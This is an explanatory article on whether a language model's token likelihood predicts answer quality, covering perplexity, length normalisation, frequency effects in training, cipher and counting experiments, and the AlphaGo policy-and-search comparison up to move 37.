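# How well token likelihood tracks the quality of a language model's outputs

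## Token probabilities, sequence likelihood and the meanings of quality

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to any piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants use such models to write answers, drawing one small piece of text at a time from those probabilities. Because the model already computes an answer's probability while writing it, researchers have long treated that probability as a rough guide to the answer's quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, set out the reasoning that a model which has learned mostly from human writing should give high probability to human-like text, and that readers should judge such text to be better. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, describe a similar argument for questions with right answers, though they think it too simple. The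 argument is that most of the training data is correct, so correct answers should be more probable than incorrect ones.

Suppose someone asks a model for code to compute the variance of a long stream of sensor readings, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. The textbook shortcut takes the average of the squares and subtracts the square of the average. It breaks down when the readings are large and close together. Readings near one billion have squares near 10¹⁸, where adjacent double-precision numbers are about 128 apart, so a true variance of 1 is lost to rounding. Welford's method avoids most of this error by updating a running average and a running sum of squared deviations with each new reading. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model writes the textbook formula in 98 of 100 attempts and Welford's method in the other two. Ranking the two methods by probability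 would then select the less accurate one.

### From tokens to whole answers

A model works in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. At every step it takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the sequence likelihood, the probability of the whole answer *y* for the prompt *x*:

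p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.18. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, so an answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a likelihood of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

For that reason people usually work with the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. In natural logarithms the three tokens score −0.69, −0.92 and −0.11, and the unrounded values add up to about −1.71. Scores closer to zero mean more likely text. Surprisal is the negative of the log-probability, so improbable text has high surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Here it is about 1.77, as if the model had been choosing at each step among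 1.77 equally likely tokens.

A likelihood applies to one exact string of tokens, but the question about variance concerns the strategy behind the answer. The probability of a strategy is the sum of the likelihoods of all the outputs that use it, whatever their variable names and comments. The textbook formula can therefore have a 98% probability even though each version of it has a probability of less than one in a million. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives a related example, which measures confidence by agreement among sampled answers. When a question has one right answer, 18 correct responses all name the same drug and confidence is 0.9. When several answers are right, the correct responses are spread among them and confidence falls to 0.3, though accuracy is the same.

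Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, replaced words in the abstracts of scientific papers with synonyms, step by step, and found that perplexity settled less than half a standard deviation from its starting value. A shift of that size from wording alone should matter little when sorting abstracts that differ widely, but it could easily reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores.

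### Entropy, temperature and the choice of model

Entropy is the average surprisal of text drawn from a distribution, and it measures how spread out the distribution is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy of the next step is 1.39 in natural-log units. If one of them has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. The mode is the single most probable output. Always choosing the most probable next token does not necessarily produce the mode. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Choosing the most probable token at each step starts with A and gives a sequence with probability 0.30, but the most probable sequence starts with B and has probability 0.36.

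Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The sampler raises each token probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. At temperature 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Zenn and Geiping give the exponent instead of the temperature, so their setting of 4 is a temperature of 0.25. Lowering the temperature is one form of sharpening, which is any change to a model or its sampling that makes already likely outputs more likely.

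The probability of an answer also depends on which model computes it. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards, and the resulting post-trained model can give quite different probabilities to the same answer. The model that scores a text is not always the one that generated it. Tan and colleagues, for instance, sample text from a post-trained model and score it with that model's base version. A claim that likely text is good (or bad) therefore needs to name the scoring model.

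### Short answers against long ones

Every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one, so long answers start at a disadvantage. The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The remedy can reverse a ranking, as two invented answers show:

| | Tokens | Probability of each token | Total log-probability | Log-probability per token |
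|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 4 | 0.5 | −2.77 | −0.69 |
| Long answer | 20 | 0.8 | −4.46 | −0.22 |

The short answer has the higher total likelihood, about 6% against 1%, but the long answer scores clearly higher per token because each of its tokens was easier to predict.

The total is the probability that the model would produce that answer, but using it to choose among options of different lengths may often favour the shortest, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns. The per-token score removes that bias, but *MARS* (2024) notes that the normalised score is no longer a probability distribution over answers. It can also overcorrect. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of grammar learning, compared singular verbs that take two tokens with plural forms that take one. After the early stages of training,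 the two-token verb always had the higher per-token score. A plausible reason is that the second piece of a split word is easy to guess from the first, which raises the average.

Per-token scores also depend on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Two models that give a sentence the same total log-probability of −6 will have per-token scores of −2 and −1 if one cuts it into three tokens and the other into six. *Beyond Metrics* (2024), a review of evaluation frameworks, recommends dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes instead, which removes this dependence. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which by itself lowers their perplexity per token.

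A further correction subtracts the log-probability that an answer has without the question, so that a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common everywhere. No single scheme suits every task. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compared the schemes on each task using 15 models, and needed no length correction for a test whose only answers are the single tokens "yes" and "no".

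### What "good" can mean

Correctness is the easiest kind of quality to define. Zenn and Geiping score each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, on six benchmarks including mathematics problems, programming tasks and medical questions. This scoring needs a verifier, which is a check that does not depend on the model's own probabilities, such as a proof checker or a test suite for code. The score reflects only the errors that the verifier can detect. For example, both ways of computing variance pass a test suite that uses only small sensor readings, but the textbook formula fails a suite with readings near one billion.

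With the stricter suite, the model in the example succeeds on 2% of single attempts. Its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, rises to about 87% for k = 100 if the attempts are independent. Repeated sampling may therefore produce a correct solution even when one is improbable on any single attempt, but identifying it requires a criterion other than likelihood.

Human ratings reflect clarity and style as well as truth, and people can judge only what they notice. A reader who doesn't know about the rounding problem may well prefer the shorter formula. People can also rate parts of an answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had human evaluators look for signs of poor reasoning in the steps that led to an answer. A sound final answer can still follow from poor steps.

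Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often train a second neural network, called a reward model, on people's rankings of outputs and use it to score new ones. Tan and colleagues note that "quality" in work on preference-trained models often means this reward score. The score predicts what people would prefer, and it can misjudge outputs that people would judge correctly.

Quality can also mean later impact, or how much use a work finds after it is released. Zhang and Evans compared the perplexity of paper abstracts with citations, awards and places on year-end lists of breakthroughs. They chose more than two million papers published just after the training cutoffs of five models, so that the models could not have memorised them. Impact comes closest to what people mean by a valuable idea, but it takes years to appear and depends on the fashions and resources of a paper's field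 as well as its merit. Zhang and Evans also collected reviewers' ratings for 8,005 conference papers, but these measure human judgement of a paper, which may differ from its later impact.

### Different questions, or different answers to one question

A finding that likelihood "predicts correctness" can mean two separate things. An across-prompt comparison tests whether, among answers to different questions, the more likely ones are more often right. A within-prompt comparison tests this among several answers to the same question. Zenn and Geiping call these "within-dataset" and "within-sample" correlation, terms that are easy to misread. Likelihood can predict correctness across prompts but completely fail to predict it within a prompt. The table shows invented log-probabilities for eight answers of equal length, four to an easy question and four to a hard one.

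| Order of likelihood | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | −2.0, correct | −7.0, wrong |
| Second | −2.2, wrong | −7.2, correct |
| Third | −2.4, correct | −7.4, wrong |
| Least likely | −2.6, correct | −7.6, wrong |

Ten pairs can be made from a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other, and the correct answer has the higher log-probability in nine of them. A user deciding which answers to double-check could therefore start with the least probable ones. But when both answers in a pair are to the same question, the correct one has the higher log-probability in only three of six pairs, the same as chance. Picking the most probable answer to each question gets one of the two right, which is also the average for picking at random (75% on the easy question, 25% on the hard one). The log-probabilities in this example reflect how hard each question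 is but don't help identify the correct answer to it.

Taubenfeld and colleagues give a starker example. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a confidence score assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, because it matches the actual success rate, but it is useless for choosing among answers to the same question. To measure how well a score does this, they define within-question discrimination as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question in which the correct answer has the higher score. For the table above, it is 0.5.

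Zenn and Geiping observed this gap in practice, often finding a positive relation across prompts and no consistent one within them. The choice between the textbook formula and Welford's method is a within-prompt choice, so no amount of evidence that models are more often right on questions where their answers are probable can settle it. Zhang and Evans's comparison has a similar limit. It ranks abstracts about different discoveries, so it cannot be used to judge which of two approaches to one problem deserves more confidence.

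### Perplexity as a measure of the model

Researchers also compare models by measuring the perplexity each one gives to the same human text, which none of them has trained on. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better, but it is little direct evidence of whether any particular output is good. A broken model that repeats one word forever with near certainty would give its own outputs a perplexity close to 1, the best possible value, but would give human prose a very high perplexity.

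*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its base models, which are of this kind because all 13 were tested on one fixed set of data from the company's own codebase. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of capability. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that perplexity is an excellent research tool but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

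## Why training makes likelihood follow how common an answer is

Developers train a base model on a very large collection of text. At each position in a passage, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token the author wrote. The penalty, or loss, is that token's surprisal, so the total loss on an answer is the answer's surprisal.

Let q(y | x) be the share of cases in the training text in which answer *y* follows prompt *x*. The average loss on that prompt is

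−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) = H(q) + Σ q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. H(q) is the entropy of the answers people wrote, which no change to the model can reduce. The last sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q for every answer and positive otherwise. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a model that reproduces the proportions in its training text.

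Suppose 70% of writers answer a question one way and 30% another, and the minority is right. A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.61. A model that assigns the correct answer a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.64, so further training would lower that probability towards 30%. An answer's correctness affects the loss only through how often people write that answer.

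Likelihood follows how often an answer appears in the training text, which can differ from how many people believe it. An answer that a thousand websites copy counts a thousand times unless developers remove the duplicates, and filters that drop poor pages raise the share of good answers. Most exact prompts appear once or never, so the model estimates the proportions of answers from similar prompts. Frequency partly explains why a model defaults to one method, and the training objective itself builds in this effect, but reinforcement learning experiments also point to other causes.

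### A mixture of authors

Many kinds of people write training text, and a prompt rarely settles which kind is writing. If *a* stands for a kind of author, the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ p(a | x) × p(y | a, x)

with the sum running over kinds of author. Here p(a | x) is the chance that an author of kind *a* is writing, given the prompt, and p(y | a, x) is the chance that such an author would write *y*. The equation describes the distribution and does not require the model to store a list of authors. It works equally well for a strategy in place of an exact text.

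People solve some programming problems by one of two methods. For example, they might compute variance with the textbook formula (method A) or Welford's method (method B). The proportions in this example are invented.

| | Share of authors | Use A | Use B | Use something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 90% | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Experts | 10% | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| All authors | 100% | 87% | 8.9% | 4.1% |

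Method B gets 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.089, and method A gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87. Suppose A works 60% of the time, B works 95% of the time and anything else always fails. Swapping the success rates of A and B would not change either method's probability. A model that matches this population succeeds about 61% of the time, the same rate as its average author, although always using B would succeed 95% of the time. Similarly, a network that imitates human players of a game can give a low probability to a strong but unusual move, as with move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo.

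The prompt can change the mix of likely authors. If it raises the expert share from 10% to 90%, method B rises to 72%, method A falls to 23%, and the model's success rate goes up to 82%. Moving the odds of an expert from 1:9 to 9:1 requires a prompt that is 81 times as likely to come from an expert as from a beginner. A weaker hint is enough to put B ahead of A, which happens once experts make up about 59% of the likely authors. In either case, the prompt shifts the model's predictions toward authors with better habits without teaching it anything new about the two methods.

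The opening of an answer is also evidence of who is writing. Experts account for 0.080 of B's 0.089, so once the model has written a line that only method B would need, the expert share is 90%. The rest of the text is then roughly as predictable as expert writing usually is. B's low probability therefore comes from the few tokens where the two methods differ, and length normalisation nearly removes its effect. Choosing B over A lowers the total log-probability by 2.28, which is about 0.011 per token in a 200-token answer. Small differences in phrasing could easily outweigh that.

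### Strategy and wording

If each text uses only one strategy *s*, its likelihood splits into two factors:

p(y | x) = p(s | x) × p(y | s, x)

The likelihood of an answer is the probability of its strategy multiplied by the probability of its exact wording given that strategy. Suppose a model uses method A in 87% of its answers and method B in 8.9%. People write method A in 1,000 equally common ways, but nearly everyone copies method B from a few reference implementations, so B has only 50 equally common versions. Each version of A then has a likelihood of 0.087%, and each version of B has 0.178%. The most probable single text therefore uses method B, even though sampled answers use method A almost ten times as often.

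If the numbers of wordings are reversed, each version of A is about 200 times as likely as each version of B, which greatly exaggerates the gap between the strategies. So the likelihoods of two texts can misstate the relative probability of their strategies in either direction. Sampling many answers and counting how many use a strategy gives a better estimate of its probability. In a hundred samples from this model, about nine should use method B.

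One practical difficulty is deciding when two answers use the same strategy. It is enough to group numerical answers by their final number, but grouping code or proofs partly depends on judging which differences matter.

### When the common answer is the right one

Commonness can also favour the correct answer. If only 30% of authors get a calculation right and the other 70% make seventy different errors, each made by 1% of authors, then most of the training text on this question is wrong. But the correct answer is still thirty times as likely as any single error, so choosing the most probable answer is always right, while one random sample is right only 30% of the time.

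Zenn and Geiping thought it too simple to argue that likely answers should be right because most training data is correct. A correct majority is neither necessary nor sufficient for the most likely answer to be right. If 60% of writers are right but divide evenly among twenty acceptable answers, each of those answers has a 3% share, and a single error shared by the other 40% is far more common than any of them.

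A wrong answer can become more likely than the correct one when many people make the same mistake. Arithmetic slips tend to produce many different wrong answers, but misconceptions lead people to the same one because they pick them up from the same sources. If half of the wrong authors in the calculation shared one misconception, their answer would have a 35% share and overtake the correct answer. Method A in the earlier example is a shared habit of this kind, since beginners learn it from the same textbooks. Likelihood might therefore be a better guide to correctness on problems where people make careless errors than on problems where the usual approach is wrong.

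### Training on correct answers alone

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training only on answers known to be right. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case mathematically. A question may have many correct answers, and a demonstrator supplies one for each training question. The learner has to produce a correct answer to each new question, but any correct answer will do, so it does not need to match how often the demonstrator uses each one. Language model training still pushes the learner towards matching those proportions, because it follows maximum likelihood. This rule considers a set of candidate policies, each of which assigns probabilities to the answers to each question, and picks the one that gives the demonstrations the highest probability.

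Whether this works depends on what the learner can assume. The favourable result requires the demonstrator's policy to be one of a finite number N of candidates. If the demonstrator always gives a best possible answer, then after *m* demonstrations the learned policy's success rate falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 6 log(2N/δ)/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about one percentage point. If the demonstrator sometimes gives worse answers, the simplest bound is the square root of this, or about ten points. Both bounds limit how far the learned policy can fall short of the demonstrator, but they don't guarantee that it will do better. If the demonstrator is the mixed population above, the success rate it sets for comparison is 61%.

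That condition is strong, because it requires modelling how particular people choose among correct answers. Joshi and colleagues think it more natural to assume only that the rule for what counts as correct is among a small number of candidates, and they prove that maximum likelihood can then fail even if every demonstration is correct. Consider an example in the spirit of their second theorem, in which a question has ten possible answers. Six are correct under the true rule and five under a rival rule, with only one answer correct under both. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. The learner considers two policies, each of which spreads its probability evenly over one rule's correct answers. The policy for the true rule gives each demonstration probability 1/6 and the policy for the rival rule gives it 1/5, so maximum likelihood picks the rival policy. That policy's answers are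 correct only one time in five, and training on more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change the choice.

Joshi and colleagues also give a procedure that does work under the weaker assumption. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule and gives the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it discards every rule that the demonstration contradicts and doubles the weight of each remaining rule under which the procedure's answer was wrong. With 1,000 candidate rules and demonstrations that are always correct, it makes at most nine mistakes.

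The failures show that correct training data alone does not ensure that the policy with the highest likelihood gives correct answers. They are worst cases that depend on which policies the learner considers, so they do not imply that a real language model trained on correct answers will do badly.

### Rare text gets less than its share

Real training is finite, so a model only approximates the proportions in its training text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured the resulting error in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from that language, and compared the new models' probability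 estimates with the true probabilities on 500,000 other sentences from it.

The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. The average error on training sentences fell to about zero after roughly five passes through the data, for rare and common sentences alike, but the error on unseen sentences never fell that far. Training on up to 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

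This suggests that a specific expert answer such as method B may get even less probability than its share of the training text would imply. Method A does not necessarily gain what method B loses. LeBrun and colleagues found that the models gave too much probability to ill-formed sentences, which the researchers had made by altering well-formed ones. They did not find the missing probability among the most common sentences. The models were small by current standards, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a frontier model.

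### Meaning, grammar and unusual words

Linguists have a version of the same problem. They would like to use a model's probabilities to find out what it has learned about grammar, but a sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because people seldom have reason to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two causes with a formula much like the mixture of authors:

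P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

*s* is the sentence, *m* is a message the writer may have wanted to convey, and *g* indicates whether the writer expressed it grammatically. The sum runs over all messages and both values of *g*. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but it may still be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about an unnamed man far more often than about someone called Cordelia. In a test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people mostly write about one moon.

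They derived three predictions from the formula and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language:

- In a minimal pair, which is two sentences with nearly the same meaning of which only one is grammatical, the log-probabilities should rise and fall together from pair to pair, because both depend on the same message. They did, and the correlation weakened as the two meanings moved apart.
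- Within such pairs, a larger gap in log-probability should go with a larger gap in how acceptable people find the sentences. This held in both languages. The expected weakening for less closely matched pairs appeared in English but not clearly in Chinese.
- Without pairing, probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. The test measured the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one, and no model or scoring formula got past 0.75. On standard minimal pairs the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

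The difference between 75% and 80% is smaller than the theory might suggest, and the 75% figure was the best of several scores, some of which correct for length and word frequency. The direction of the difference still matters for comparing answers. Two versions of Welford's method, one with a bug, are close to a minimal pair, so likelihood has a fair chance of favouring the correct one. Welford's method and the textbook formula differ in strategy, which corresponds to the message here, and the more common strategy can receive the higher likelihood regardless of its quality. Both comparisons are between answers to the same question, so holding the question fixed does not by itself remove the effect of how common an answer is.

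White and Arase (2026) varied word frequency directly in *FreqBLiMP*. They took an existing test with 67 types of grammatical contrast and generated 1,000 new minimal pairs for each type in each of three frequency bands. In the rarest band, the nouns, verbs and adjectives occur less than about once in six million words of text. Across the base models they tested, the average log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences was 2.58 lower in the rarest band than in the most frequent one. In natural logarithms, that makes each word about thirteen times less probable.

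The share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from the most frequent band to the rarest, depending on the model. The largest drop, from 78.6% to 76.0%, was in the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Rare words lowered the scores of both sentences by similar amounts, so their order usually stayed the same.

Some losses were larger than the average. Performance held steady or improved slightly on contrasts visible in the form of the words, such as singular and plural agreement. It fell most where the model needed to know something about one particular word, for instance that a person can be "lugged" but not "lolled", or that the rare noun "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun) refers to a woman. If answers behave like sentences in this respect, a model may give an unusual solution a low score and still be able to tell a good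 version of it from a bad one. The exception would be errors that can be recognized only with specific knowledge of the unusual method, because a model has the least text from which to learn that.

### Tasks in which commonness should not matter

In the examples so far, the common answer was arguably what the prompt called for. The effect is easier to isolate in tasks where a simple procedure finds the one right answer, because how often that answer appears in ordinary text should not matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them of this type. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.

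One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The researchers encoded three sets of sentences. The first came from a news site. For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and for the third they shuffled most of the words in the second set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly and 13% of the least probable. Other tasks gave similar results:

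| GPT-4's task | Accuracy, probable answer | Accuracy, improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form a word from the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. McCoy and colleagues had used 30 lists of each length, so these figures correspond to 29 and 5 correct answers. They also compared frequently written numbers with less frequent neighbours, keeping the average size the same, and found much higher accuracy for the frequent ones,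 so the size of the numbers did not explain the pattern.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is how common the output is in general. For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every decoding except the right one, so the second should make no difference. A neural network's estimates are not that exact. One test sentence decoded to "Well, if they don't code, so be it", a deliberately odd version of a sentence with "come". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's estimates make "code" fit the cipher text 20 times better than "come", but that the sentence with "come" is 100 times as common. The wrong decoding then wins by five to one. On a set of sentences altered in this way, both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. In one case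 GPT-4 turned names that were "chanted" for security reasons into names that were "changed".

The rule also predicts that commonness will matter more when the model is less sure how to do the task. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) is an expanded version that covers five models and all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three shifts that are most common online (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% for every other shift. With a shift of 10, it once answered with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. When the input hardly constrains the answer, the answer depends mostly on P(output), which is high for famous quotations. But Anthropic's Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, though it too was better at 13. Its accuracy at forming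 words from initials did not depend significantly on how common the word was.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about how well likelihood tracks quality, because the researchers used GPT-2 to measure how probable each correct answer was in general and did not record the likelihood GPT-4 gave its own answers. The results therefore show that models make more mistakes when the right answer is unusual, but not whether a user could have spotted those mistakes from the model's likelihoods. McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers are harder for the models, not impossible. They asked most questions directly, without prompting the models to work step by step.

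### Reasoning models and later tests

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reasoning successfully through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 and found that the effect of answer probability was smaller but still present. On the rot-13 task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The lower figure was close to GPT-4's best result. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks in which the researchers varied answer probability.

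The rarity of the task, unlike the rarity of the answer, now had almost no effect on accuracy. Forming a word from the second letters of a list is much less common than using the first letters, but o1 scored 99.9% on the rarer task and 100% on the common one. Scores this high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the messages were improbable, it decoded the common shift of 13 better than the rare shift of 12. They suggest that probability could affect the model while it writes its reasoning or when it chooses between lines of reasoning, but they could not check because OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden.

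Two 2025 papers on other models are consistent with this. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o decoded a cipher correctly when the answer was an ordinary phrase about good deeds. When the answer began with the meaningless string "rakibo", it wrote out the right reasoning but still gave "ranker" as the first word. This is only one example, but the error came in the final answer, after the correct reasoning. *CipherBank* compared familiar text, such as quotations from Shakespeare, with text people might actually want to encrypt, such as private data. Models generally decrypted the familiar text better, which the paper attributes to their filling in plausible language instead of following the cipher's rule.

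*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) provides the closest evidence for 2026 models. It tested more than a hundred model variants on counting repeated symbols in longer and longer lists. Each model was reliable up to some limit and then failed abruptly. Wrong answers clustered on round numbers, especially multiples of 10 and 100, and were seldom close to the true count. The most frequent guess was 500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 jumped to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far from those numbers. The smaller Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and then repeated answers such as 60 and 100. Reasoning versions of the same models often used several times as many tokens, but their limits rose only slightly and sometimes fell.

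Dai and Fan attribute the limit to the model's internal workings. The model seems to pass through a finite series of states as it counts, and to start guessing when it runs out of them. Its guesses are what Bayes' rule would predict once the input no longer constrains the answer. GPT-4's 97% on lists of 30 letters may therefore overstate how well it counts, because a model that has lost count and defaults to 30 will be right whenever the list has 30 letters.

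## Likelihood and value compared in Go and chess

Many programs that play board games let researchers compare a move's likelihood with its value, meaning how likely it is to lead to a win. McCoy and colleagues did not make the equivalent comparison for GPT-4, between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers. In the game programs, a neural network called a policy network gives a probability to every legal move in a position. A second network, or a search through possible continuations, estimates each move's value.

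Board games also avoid several problems that complicate work with text. Comparing the legal moves in a position is a within-prompt comparison, because they are all responses to the same position. A move has no alternative wordings and no length to correct for, and the rules determine who has won. Every position has a definite result under perfect play, but nobody can calculate it for most positions in Go, because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns. In practice, value is therefore an estimate, which can also be wrong.

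### The parts of AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo works.

AlphaGo's developers began with a policy network that predicts human expert moves. They trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server. At each position, training raised the log-probability of the move the human had played. Base language models are trained on the same objective, with tokens in place of moves. On held-out positions, the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time.

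AlphaGo's value network predicts who will win from a given position. To get training data, the team first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play against its own earlier versions. This training raised the probability of moves from games it won and lowered that of moves from games it lost. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It then played about 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each. The team took only one position per game because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result, and a network trained on whole games had memorised the results.

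A tree search combines the two networks. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows a line of play. At every turn in a simulation, for either player, the search picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network trained on human games gives it. N is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and the sum runs over all moves *b* in the position. Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The constant c, which AlphaGo sets to 5, controls how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a leaf of the search tree, AlphaGo averages two estimates of the position: the value network's prediction and the result of playing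 the game out with a faster, less accurate policy. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

### One step of the search

Suppose that 10,000 simulations have all tried a move with a prior of 0.4, and that its average value, Q, is 0.10. Another move, with a prior of 0.0001, has not been tried. It has no average value yet, so this example sets its Q to 0.

| | Common move | Rare move |
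|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Visits N | 10,000 | 0 |
| Average value Q | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bonus u | 5 × 0.4 × 100 / 10,001 = 0.02 | 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / 1 = 0.05 |
| Q + u | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The next simulation tries the common move again. If the search is choosing between only these two moves and the common move's average stays the same, the rare move gets its first visit after about 48,000 simulations. If that visit returns a value of 0.6, the rare move's score rises to about 0.65, compared with 0.11 for the common move, and the search keeps returning to the rare move as long as its average stays high.

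The prior therefore mostly determines how soon the search tries a move, and the value determines how much the search explores it afterwards. A strong move with a very low prior can be missed if AlphaGo runs out of time before trying it.

Silver and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributes by running a tournament between versions of the program, rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The human-trained policy network, playing without any search, rated 1517, above the 1298 of Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. This suggests that the estimated probability of an expert playing a move is a fairly good guide to the move's quality. But the full program rated 2890, and it rated 2077 when a simpler predictor of human moves supplied all the prior probabilities for its search. A language model that ranks its answers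 by likelihood alone is roughly comparable to the policy network playing without search.

The human-trained network also guided the search better than its improved copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied range of promising moves, whereas the improved copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one. If they are right, a network that proposes moves for a search needs to spread its probability more widely than one that plays well on its own.

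### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won a five-game match in Seoul 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line: AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, five lines in from the edge. Almost all the commentators said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. In its summary of the match, published by Google, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

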